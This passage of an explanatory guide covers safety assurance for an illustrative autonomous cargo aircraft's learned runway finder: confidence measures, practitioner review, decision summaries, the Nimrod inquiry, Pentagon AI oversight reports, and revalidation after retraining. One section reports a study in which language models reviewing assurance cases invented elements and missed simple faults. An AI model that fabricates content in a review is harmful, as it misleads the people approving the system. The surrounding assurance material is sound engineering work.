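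In their example, Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95 when its premise is true. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief falls from 0.95 just above the evidence to 0.91 one level up and 0.86 at the top. With weaker evidence, the top claim gets 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. With no information about the evidence, the result is complete uncertainty, which is more informative than a probability of 50%.

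The calculation is clear, but the 0.95 is only illustrative, and real experts would have to justify a figure for every link. Several of the rules also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same data set. For example, eight independent audits in favour of a claim give a belief of 8/10, or 0.8. If all eight used the same faulty labels and so amount to one audit, the belief should be 1/3.

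A defined method deals with only part of Graydon and Holloway's criticism. Other people should be able to repeat the calculation, but nobody has shown that cases with a belief of 0.86 turn out better than cases with 0.74, so an approving authority should not set a pass mark. For now, the most defensible use of the method is to change one input at a time and see which affects the result most. If confidence in the cargo aircraft depends mainly on the simulator, the assessor knows to examine the simulator next.

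#### Counting defeaters

Some researchers instead count how many defeaters, or reasons for doubt, have been resolved. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing the result as two numbers, such as 40 out of 41. On this view, confidence grows as people find and answer defeaters. Others think answering a defeater only returns the argument to where it started.

The count is easy to understand, but a developer can inflate it by rephrasing ordinary claims as defeaters and then answering them. The count also gives every doubt equal weight, but answering 40 out of 41 is a poor result if the open one concerns the shared heading sensor.

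### How practitioners review cases

To find out which of these methods people use, Diemert and colleagues emailed 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19. The participants averaged 16 years' experience of assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, six in defence and four in aviation. Two analysts labelled the transcripts separately, agreeing on 57% of the detailed labels at first and on 97% after discussing them.

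| Method | Participants who described using it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the reasoning | 5 |
| Numerical confidence, on a real system | 2 |

All the participants relied on review, but only five described checking the reasoning step by step. One participant worried that people trust peer review too much. Another had worked on safety cases for several releases of a product before the team first looked for reasons to doubt a case. The team found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix.

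Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive one. Eleven of the thirteen knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system, so their objections mostly concern what they expected to happen. They doubted the results were trustworthy, and some feared that a meaningless number would be worse than none, because managers would believe it. The participant with a positive opinion found it useful to show experts a starting estimate and ask them to correct it.

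Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. Only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others. The main obstacles were extra work (13 participants) and poor guidance (12).

The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the profession as a whole. The questions were also open-ended, and some participants may have used methods they did not think to mention. The interviews are good evidence of how experienced people think about review. To find out which method catches the most faults, someone would have to give the same flawed cases to different reviewers and count the faults each one found.

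### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues used language models to review four published assurance cases. They converted the diagrams to structured text and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review each case against the four stages of the GSN standard. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with an example of a human review. They ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

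The models rated each case from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors). Their average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was negative in nine of twelve comparisons and never higher than 0.15.

The written comments were more useful than the ratings. In a safety case for a medical infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of overdose, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. On a scale where 1 is the most informative, reviews with these instructions averaged between 1.1 and 2.05, compared with between 2.65 and 3.65 for the plain request.

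All four models sometimes invented things, including elements that were not in the case. They also missed simple faults. Two of the cases used the same label for more than one element, and the models did not always list all the duplicates when prompted to. A short conventional program could find every duplicate label, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

The scores for the comments are weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests, because one of the paper's authors rated all 960, after agreeing guidelines with a colleague. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate how many the models missed. The cases were also small, with at most 76 elements each, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, but an assessor should test one before relying on it. The assessor could plant 20 known faults,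 such as a missing side claim or a report on the wrong version, in an old case, then count the faults the model finds and the false ones it reports.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the models' reviews. For the cargo aircraft, the assessor could reasonably use a model to suggest defeaters to investigate, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The assessor should not treat the model's approval of a step as evidence that the step is sound. A military project must also check that it is allowed to share the contents of the case with the model.

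### Review checklist

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the top claim cover what the developer wants permission to do? | The case is for trials, but the request is for service |
| Is the scope clear? | Two readers disagree about whether it includes a dirt strip at dusk |
| Can someone test every important term? | "Adequate" or "representative" has no definition |
| Does each conclusion follow from its premises? | The assessor can describe a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false |
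| Does each step have its own justification? | The side claim is missing, or repeats the conclusion in other words |
| Does the argument avoid assuming what it sets out to prove? | The simulator supports the network, and the network supports the simulator |
| Does each report establish the claim above it? | Only the report's title matches the claim |
| Do the results come from the version that will fly? | The weights, camera, lens or processor have changed |
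| Can the assessor reproduce a sample of results? | The raw data are missing or give a different answer |
| Did the developer set the pass mark before the test? | The pass mark has a later date than the results |
| Does every hazard lead to a requirement, a test and a result? | The trail stops before the result |
| Do the tests cover combinations of conditions? | The audit counts snow and dusk separately |
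| Does the record include failures and abandoned tests? | Every test in the log is a success |
| Are the parts that the case treats as independent really independent? | They share a sensor, a data set or a power supply |
| Has someone outside the team tried to refute the case? | All the recorded doubts are about wording or layout |
| Does evidence answer each defeater? | The developer closed it with a promise of future work |
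| Has a named person accepted each remaining doubt? | Nobody has worked out what happens if the doubt is right |
| If the case gives a figure for confidence, can its writer defend the inputs? | A small change to one input would reverse the decision |

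## Presenting the case for approval

The independent assessor has reviewed the cargo aircraft's case, and some doubts remain. The approving authority now has to decide whether to accept them. The authority may be a senior officer or official with an hour to spare, who will rely on a summary, so its writer has a lot of influence over the decision. All figures for the cargo aircraft in this section are illustrative.

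### What the Nimrod's approvers heard

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry for the British government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The fleet already had a safety case, but he believed a careful one would have prevented the accident.

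BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case and left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard involving the duct was in both groups.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task and that their customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, could sign it off. According to Haddon-Cave, they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were open or unclassified. Many of those hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the decision without reading any of them. The project team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

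Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct and easy to understand. A shorter case would have helped here, but the short account that BAE's representatives gave at the meetings left out the most important number, the count of open hazards. That count should therefore come straight from the hazard log, and the assessor should check it before the approver sees it.

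### What the approver needs to know

The summary should start with the exact use requested. "Approve the landing system" could mean a test at an empty airfield or nightly flights to a crowded base, so the request should state the scope that the assessor checked and an end date.

Each residual risk needs an estimate of its size and a named owner who can act on it. The base commander can keep fuel trucks away from the runway, for example, but the developer's safety engineer cannot. The estimate should also show how much it would change if its main assumption is wrong. An approver who is told to expect one accident in 1,000,000 landings may decide differently on learning that the rate could be 100 times higher.

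An acceptance criterion may be unmet because the system failed it or because nobody has tested it. A phrase such as "work continues" can hide either situation. It can also hide open defeaters, which are unresolved doubts about the assurance argument, so the summary should state what would follow if each doubt proved correct.

The assessor should write any dissent personally, and the developer should not edit it. Even if the assessor agrees, the summary should state what the assessor read and checked. QinetiQ's support for the Nimrod case would have looked much weaker with that information beside it.

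Finally, the approver needs to know what would end the approval. A useful condition specifies an event that someone will measure and a person with the power to stop flights when it happens. A condition such as "if safety becomes a concern" leaves the operator to argue after an incident about whether it has been met.

### The system card

A system card gives more detail than a decision summary but is much shorter than the full case. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, designed one for British security bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their card has six parts:

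| Part | Possible content for the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|
| Summary information | What the system is, its version, and how far supply missions depend on it |
| Mission properties and legal compliance | The bases it serves and the permissions it needs to fly there |
| Supply chain | Who labelled the images, and where the camera and software libraries came from |
| Performance and security | Error rates in each condition, and the results of attempts to deceive the camera |
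| Ethical considerations | The risks to ground crews and other people near the runway |
| Iterative requirements | When to repeat the tests and update the card |

The first part is for senior people who are short of time. One told the researchers about needing headline points and an assurance that trusted experts had looked closely. This part also covers how "load bearing" the system is, meaning how much the organisation depends on it. Dependence affects the decision because a commander whose base has no other source of supplies will resist grounding the aircraft. A condition for withdrawing approval may therefore not work unless the operator keeps another supply route open.

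Powell and Oswald chose this format after comparing others. One of their interviewees complained that people can fill in a model card with opinions. A full argument puts more pressure on suppliers to support their claims, but it takes a lot of work, non-specialists struggle to read it, and its varying structure makes systems hard to compare. A card with fixed headings makes comparison easier and shows when a section is empty. Powell and Oswald also want guidance on what counts as good evidence for each entry.

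They treat the completed card as the assurance case itself. That may suit a tool that helps analysts sort documents, but it's risky for an aircraft that lands itself. The performance section could report the network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate accurately without anyone explaining why the network and monitor fail independently. For the cargo aircraft, the card is better as a summary of the argument, with each entry linked to the claim it came from. The researchers discussed how the card would apply to hypothetical systems and recommended trials on real ones, so they had not yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

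### A decision summary for the cargo aircraft

The developer has given the monitor its own heading sensor, which removes the shared cause of error that most worried the assessor. It has also repeated the test landings affected by the new lens coating. The summary might now look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Use requested** | Four aircraft with network version 12 to land without a pilot at bases A, B and C, by day and at dusk, with vehicles parked in their usual places. About 10,000 landings, over 12 months |
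| **Not covered** | Snow at dusk; sun lower than 5 degrees where a wet taxiway lies beside the runway |
| **Reason for the request** | Road convoys to these bases cause about four serious casualties a year |
| **Main residual risk** | A misleading estimate puts an aircraft off the runway and it hits an occupied truck. Expected rate of off-runway landings: one a century if the monitor works as the tests suggest, one a year if it misses 1 in 10 real errors. Owner: commander of the supply force |
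| **Other residual risk** | Repeated false alarms leave an aircraft short of fuel. Owner: head of flight operations |
| **Hazards** | 40 identified, 38 closed, 2 open (the two risks above) |
| **Criteria not met** | False alarms on 1 good approach in 20, against a limit of 1 in 50 |
| **Criteria not demonstrated** | The monitor's miss rate on real errors. It caught all 2,995 artificial ones |
| **Open defeater** | The artificial errors may not resemble real ones. If so, accidents could be 100 times more frequent than the target |
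| **Waivers** | None |
| **Assessor's opinion** | "I read the whole argument and recalculated 299 test results. I support a trial with nobody near the runway. I do not support landings beside occupied vehicles." |
| **Stop flying if** | The monitor misses any misleading estimate; the network gives seven or more in the first 3,000 landings; or anyone changes the network, camera or lens without approval. Authority to stop: head of flight operations |
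| **Developer's recommendation** | Approve the use requested |
| **Decision, name, date and expiry** | |

The limit is seven misleading estimates in 3,000 landings because a network at exactly the maximum allowed rate of 1 in 1,000 would give three on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. A single miss by the monitor is enough to stop flights because, if its miss rate were 1 in 1,000 as the developer claims, the chance of it missing any of three misleading estimates would be only about 0.3%.

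Both conditions depend on measuring the aircraft's true position on every landing. Without those measurements, no one would notice a misleading estimate that caused no harm, or the monitor's failure to detect it.

### Approve, limit, try or refuse

The approver could grant the request as it stands, against the assessor's advice, and accept the possibility of an accident every year beside occupied trucks. An approver can overrule an assessor, but should record why.

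Approval with limits permits normal service in a narrower set of conditions. Here, the aircraft could serve all three bases if the commanders kept people and vehicles away from the runway during each landing. The limit reduces the harm from an accident without making one less likely. It also has to be practical, because drivers will be tempted to cross the cleared area if the only road to the fuel store runs through it.

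A trial, by contrast, is mainly for collecting evidence, so it needs a fixed end and a plan for using the results. Suppose the approver allows 3,000 landings at base A with the area clear. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 real errors, there is about a one in four chance that an aircraft will leave the runway during the trial. The approver should accept that possible loss in advance or choose a shorter trial. The approval should expire automatically, because a trial that successive managers extend can turn into regular service that nobody approved.

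Refusal is appropriate if no workable limit makes the risk tolerable, or if the evidence is too poor to estimate the risk. The approver should say what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise, the developer may resubmit a longer case that still lacks that evidence.

Based on this summary, the choice is between a trial and service with the runway area clear. A trial would reduce the operator's potential losses if the monitor is even worse than the assessor fears. If the monitor caught nothing, the fleet would have about ten accidents a year in full service and about three during the trial, though the rule on missed errors should stop flights after the first. A trial at one base would also show whether the commander can keep the area clear before two more bases have to.

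### Widening the limits

Builders of autonomous ships face the same problem. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, expect most vessels to switch between autonomous operation and human control for some time, even within a single voyage. They call for assurance in increments and a gradual expansion of the "operational risk envelope", the range of conditions and risks in which the system may operate. For the cargo aircraft, the approver could set out the stages before the trial begins:

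| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Base A, by day, with nobody near the runway | 3,000 landings with fewer than seven misleading estimates, all caught; good results at dusk from approaches that a pilot controls |
| Limited service | All three bases, by day and at dusk, with nobody near the runway | 29 real misleading estimates, all caught; a comparison that shows the artificial errors resemble them |
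| Wider service | As above, with vehicles parked in their usual places | |

Before the system moves on from the trial, the approver needs to count the misleading estimates and check what the monitor did about each one. An accident-free trial would not be enough, because the trial would probably end without an accident even if the monitor missed 1 in 10 real errors.

If the monitor caught 29 real misleading estimates in a row, the assessor could rule out the main fear, that it misses 1 in 10, because such a monitor would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. At one misleading estimate per 1,000 landings, the fleet would take about three years to collect 29. They would help show whether the artificial errors were a fair test, but would not establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

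Evidence must also be relevant to the restriction an operator wants lifted, so the table should show which flights would help lift each one.

### Who checks the Pentagon's AI projects

A summary like this is useful only if someone independent has checked it and someone monitors the aircraft afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published two reports in 2026 that cast doubt on both the checking and the monitoring in the United States.

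#### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and one of these projects was automatic target recognition.

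*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article published by KJZZ, reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that has not. The third is more worrying, because if nobody monitors a system, the approver cannot rely on withdrawal conditions that depend on in-service data. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. GAO says the survey of ten projects does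 not generalise to all 378, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the report. The post also describes a complaint in an Air Force response about too little transparency in the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. An approver who receives a summary of such a model may be reading claims that nobody in government has been able to check.

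Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the central office supporting these projects had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

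GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, and Bot Mutiny reports that it did so by email. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. A stronger reason for doubt is that officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

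#### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of new weapons, independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the director's office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

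Sources differ on the size of the cut. GAO's published table of civilian posts totals 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's slides for a starting figure of 126. The table may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished.

The office's list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* explains that this was partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The gap in oversight is clearer in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects there. Its staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid testing. If the Pentagon bought the cargo aircraft this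 way, the office might never look at it.

GAO identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. It made no formal recommendations, and the department gave only technical comments. Hegseth had justified the cuts in his original memorandum by projecting savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient force. In their letter, members of Congress asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure and complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Without those reports, outsiders are less able to check what approvers knew.

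### The Barrier Removal Board

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

The board cannot waive the operational test office's approval of operational test plans for major acquisition programmes, because the law requires it. But much of the other work in an assurance case is required only by internal policies and standards, which the board could presumably set aside. For the cargo aircraft, it might waive an internal rule that a separate team must hold the verification data. The test report would look the same, but the evidence would be weaker. The summary therefore needs its line for waivers, and each entry should name the claim that depended on the missing work.

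Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think the Pentagon should have removed many of these barriers long ago, but they object that it has not built up the staff, policy and facilities to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. That suggests waivers alone do not guarantee speed, though Kane and Chaudhry do not establish what caused the delay.

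### The cost of delay

Hegseth has stated the case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is serious because troops who wait for better equipment keep using worse equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A learned component designed at the start of such a programme would be obsolete by the end.

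Programmes often blame these delays on problems found in testing. GAO traces many of the delays to unrealistic plans made years earlier, which prove unworkable when tests show how the weapon really performs. If that is right, cutting the tests would hide the faults without shortening the work needed to fix them. GAO wants programmes to involve testers from the start and test in repeated small steps. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of the 13, according to the letter from Congress.

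An approver can include the harm caused by delay in the decision. If the cargo aircraft would replace all the road convoys, waiting six months for more tests would lead to about two serious casualties. On the assessor's worst estimate, full service over the same six months would lead to an average of 0.5 off-runway landings, most of which would probably hit nobody. These figures give the approver good reason to start flying soon, and perhaps to go straight to limited service at all three bases. They are a much weaker reason to allow landings beside occupied trucks, because moving the trucks takes minutes and does not delay the aircraft's entry into service.

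## Keeping the case valid after a change

Suppose the approver has let the cargo aircraft into limited service with version 12 of its network, on condition that people and vehicles stay away from the runway. The case supporting that decision describes the aircraft and its surroundings on one date. Kapusta and colleagues argue that a system should count as assured only while someone maintains that assurance. The operator therefore needs to know which events affect the case and which parts to review after each one. All figures for the cargo aircraft in this section are illustrative.

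### What can invalidate a case

| Change | Claims to reopen | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The network is accurate in every condition; the monitor catches its errors | Test landings; fault-injection tests using the new network's typical errors |
| New camera, processor or software | The images resemble the training images; the network gives the same outputs on board; the monitor reacts in time | Comparison of old and new images; comparison of outputs; timing tests |
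| Wider ODD, such as a fourth base | The hazard list is complete; the data cover the ODD; the fallback is safe there | Hazard analysis; coverage audit; landings and climb-aways at the new base |
| Drift in conditions | The test landings represent service | Weather and traffic records; failure rates for each condition |
| An adversary's adaptation | The aircraft resists the attacker described in the acceptance criterion | Deception trials with a more capable attacker |
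| An assumption found false | Every claim that relied on it | Every result that the developer calculated from it |

Retraining, new equipment and a wider ODD normally begin with a change request, which prompts someone to check the case, but drift happens without a change request. Suppose version 12 gives a misleading estimate in 1 of 2,000 landings by day and 1 of 400 at dusk. With a fifth of landings at dusk, its overall rate is 0.9 per 1,000, just inside the limit of 1. If delays in the supply schedule raise the share of dusk landings to two fifths, the rate rises to 1.3 per 1,000, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

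An adversary can adapt abruptly. A painted pattern, for example, may have no effect for months until the adversary improves it, so one confirmed attempt should be enough to reopen the claim.

A false assumption can do the most damage because several pieces of evidence may rest on it. The developer used survey data to label the training images, score the test landings and measure the aircraft's true position in service. If the survey equipment was consistently 4 metres out, the labels, scores and field measurements would all agree, and the aircraft would land 4 metres off. An assessor can trace the effect through the diagram only if the writer noticed the assumption and it was recorded there.

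The draft industry standard excludes networks that keep learning in service, so each change to the runway finder's weights should trigger its own review.

### The Dstl template for change

Bloomfield and colleagues support the claim that the system will stay safe in service with a template for adaptation and change, which has three subclaims. For a new version of the runway finder, they would be:

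- **Claim 1:** The change that the parties have agreed is the right one.
  - **Evidence:** impact assessment, risk assessment, plan for repeating the tests.
- **Claim 2:** The developer has implemented the change correctly, and the operator has deployed it correctly.
  - **Evidence:** test and simulation results, deployment plan, signed update of the case.
- **Claim 3:** The infrastructure for making changes can be trusted.
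  - **Evidence:** change-control procedures, minutes of safety reviews, incident analyses.

#### The right change

Claim 1 has much the same structure as the requirements template, so the new requirements have to be well-defined, complete and valid. The impact assessment should cover more than the part that changes. For example, if a network is changed to work in heavier rain, its monitor may need sensors that also work in heavier rain.

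Bloomfield and colleagues also want the developer to compare the risk of updating with the risk of not updating. A developer who has found a serious flaw cannot treat the old version as the safe default merely because it has an approved case.

#### Correct implementation and deployment

Under Claim 2, the argument treats conventional and learned parts separately. Ordinary change procedures should be enough for the conventional parts, but the learned parts need more. After retraining, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. The developer should make this comparison separately for each condition, since an average can hide worse performance in one of them, such as snow.

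They suggest a phased roll-out because the full effect of changing a learned component may be hard to predict. Two of the four aircraft might fly the new version for a month while the others keep the old one. The operator would then have to keep separate records for each version, check that the two do not interfere with each other, and make sure that ground staff know which version is landing.

Before making the change, the developer should decide what evidence it will need, while it can still alter the logging equipment to collect that evidence. Even then, some doubt may remain. In the worked diagram by Bloomfield and colleagues, the doubt about re-verifying the learned component is still an open defeater at the end, because the new tests may not be enough to resolve it.

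#### Trustworthy infrastructure

Claim 3 concerns the people, records and procedures behind every change. They must handle different timescales, since an attack or component failure needs an immediate response, while a security update may take weeks and a change in regulations years. They must also detect changes that nobody has reported. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the hazard log and incident reports to check whether assumptions about how often hazards occur still hold.

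Records of the tools used in development can also help keep the case valid. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If a coding assistant wrote some of the monitor's tests and later proves unreliable, the developer could use that record to find which tests to replace.

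The defeaters listed for this template include changes that happen too often for the procedures to capture. One proposed answer is to let parameters change within defined acceptable ranges. That could work for a camera's exposure setting, but a range for the network's weights would mean little because nobody can tell what an individual weight does.

### What field monitoring can detect

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes drift monitoring as continuously checking a component's inputs and outputs against the baseline from training. It finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague or left to developers and operators. The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets encourage "real-time monitoring", as KJZZ reports, but some of the teams GAO surveyed did not know whether it would happen.

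#### Why rare failures give late warning

If the true rate of misleading estimates doubled to 2 in 1,000, a base that handles 100 landings a month would expect 0.2 a month, and the chance of seeing none in a month would be 0.998^100, or about 82%. The first would appear after five months on average. Even then, it would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because a network exactly at its limit of 1 in 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one in any month.

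The approval has a rule that stops flights after seven misleading estimates in the first 3,000 landings. At the doubled rate the fleet would average six in that period, so the rule would stop flights only about 39% of the time. Over 10,000 landings, a threshold of 16 would catch a doubled rate about 84% of the time, and would wrongly stop flights about 5% of the time if the network's rate were at its limit. The whole fleet takes a year to make that many landings, and the single base would take more than eight years. Combining the bases' counts gives a faster answer but can hide a problem at one of them.

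#### Measures and thresholds

The operator therefore has to track things that change sooner than the failure count:

| Measure | Investigate | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sideways error over 100 landings | Shifts by 0.3 metres | Shifts by 1 metre: land only in the best conditions | Shifts by 2 metres |
| Good approaches that the monitor rejects | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100: land only where another airfield is close | |
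| Share of landings at dusk | 22% | 25%: move landings into daylight | |
| Misleading estimates | Any | Three in one condition within 1,000 landings: remove that condition | Seven in the first 3,000 landings, or 16 in 10,000 |
| Errors that the monitor misses | | | Any |

Ordinary variation is a sensible basis for the "investigate" column. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average of 100 independent landings has a standard error of 0.1 metres. A shift of 0.3 metres in that average would then be unlikely to happen by chance, so one month's landings could be enough to detect it. If the monitor normally rejects 5 good approaches in 100, it will reject 10 or more in 100 only about 3% of the time.

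Restrictions should come from the acceptance criteria. The 25% figure is the share of dusk landings at which the overall rate reaches 1 in 1,000, given the earlier rates for day and dusk. A 1-metre shift uses up a fifth of a five-metre tolerance. Withdrawal is for results that contradict the case itself, such as an error the monitor failed to catch.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. That rate may be acceptable if the alarm starts an investigation, but not if it grounds the fleet.

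The early measures are useful only if they predict misleading estimates, and the case needs a side claim that they do. A larger average error might be the first sign that a lens is slowly clouding over, but if a network occasionally mistakes a hangar for the runway, its average error could remain the same as last year's and give no warning before a critical landing.

### A retraining decision

Suppose the field records show that most of version 12's misleading estimates occur at dusk. The operator temporarily removes dusk from the ODD, and the developer trains version 13, adding 600 recorded dusk landings to the training data. Those 600 came from the 2,995 test landings that supported version 12, so the developer has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

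| Recorded landings | Number | What they can show about version 13 | What to fly again |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dusk, now in the training data | 600 | Whether it still fails on images it has learned from | 600 at dusk |
| By day, with version 12 steering | 800 | Its error on each image, but not where it would have taken the aircraft | 800 by day, with version 13 steering |
| By day, with a pilot in control | 1,595 | Its error throughout the approach | None, if the replay succeeds |

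The developer cannot count good results on the 600 dusk landings as evidence, because the network may only have memorised them. A failure on them would still be informative. Removing them also leaves the test set with no dusk landings, although the retraining was meant to improve performance at dusk.

In the 800 landings that version 12 steered, a different estimate would have changed the aircraft's path. If version 13 had placed the runway 2 metres further left in one image, the camera would have taken the next image from a different position. The recording contains only the images from version 12's path, so a replay cannot show whether the error would have shrunk or grown. The developer might still be able to use some of these landings by showing that the two versions' estimates hardly differ from start to finish.

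When a pilot was in control, neither network affected the path. The original case already had to include an argument that a pilot's approaches resemble the aircraft's own, and the developer can reuse it. The developer replays all 1,595 piloted landings on the onboard processor, and version 13 stays within its limit each time. By themselves, these landings show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 530, at 95% confidence. Another 1,400 landings without a failure would bring the total back to 2,995.

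Before accepting that total, an assessor should check whether any of the 1,595 landings come from the same afternoons as the dusk landings now in training, with the same smear on the lens. The assessor should also check whether the team used the replays to choose version 13 from several candidates, because then they would not be an independent test.

The recordings also contain no landing that version 12 failed to handle, because a failure would have made the team retrain and restart the count. The replay is therefore unlikely to expose a weakness that both versions share, and is better at finding faults that retraining introduced.

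The monitor has not changed, but its miss rate may have, for instance if more of version 13's errors are slow drifts and fewer are sudden jumps. The developer has to repeat the fault-injection tests with errors typical of version 13. Any real errors that the monitor caught under version 12 are also weaker evidence now, because version 13 may make different ones.

Retraining is probably still worthwhile. Leaving dusk out of the operational design domain would rule out about 2,000 of the operator's 10,000 landings a year, and getting them back would take 1,400 test landings. Counting the replays as evidence seems a reasonable risk while nobody is near the runway. Before anyone parks trucks there again, the approver should ask for 2,995 new landings and treat the replay only as a regression test.

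### Models that suppliers replace often

The runway finder's developer decides when to retrain it, but an operator using a planning assistant built on a supplier's general-purpose model may not control when that model is retrained. Kane and Chaudhry argue that constant change in generative models has made the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define a material change. The contract for the planning assistant could define it as any change to the weights, built-in instructions or safety filters, and require a new version number for each one.

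Users can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a dispute over contract terms in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August 2026. A case that depends on one supplier's model should therefore include a safe way to work without it, such as having planners regularly practise making plans by hand.

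The developer can reduce the work of replacing a model by resting as few claims as possible on it. For example, if a conventional program checks that every plan leaves enough fuel to reach another airfield and rejects any that fail, the fuel claim stays largely intact when the model changes, because the program would catch the new model's fuel mistakes too. Claims about people still have to be re-examined. Planners who have learned where the old model goes wrong may trust the new one in the wrong places, particularly if its writing is more persuasive.

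### The 30-day requirement

The 9 January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, sets a target for replacing models. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

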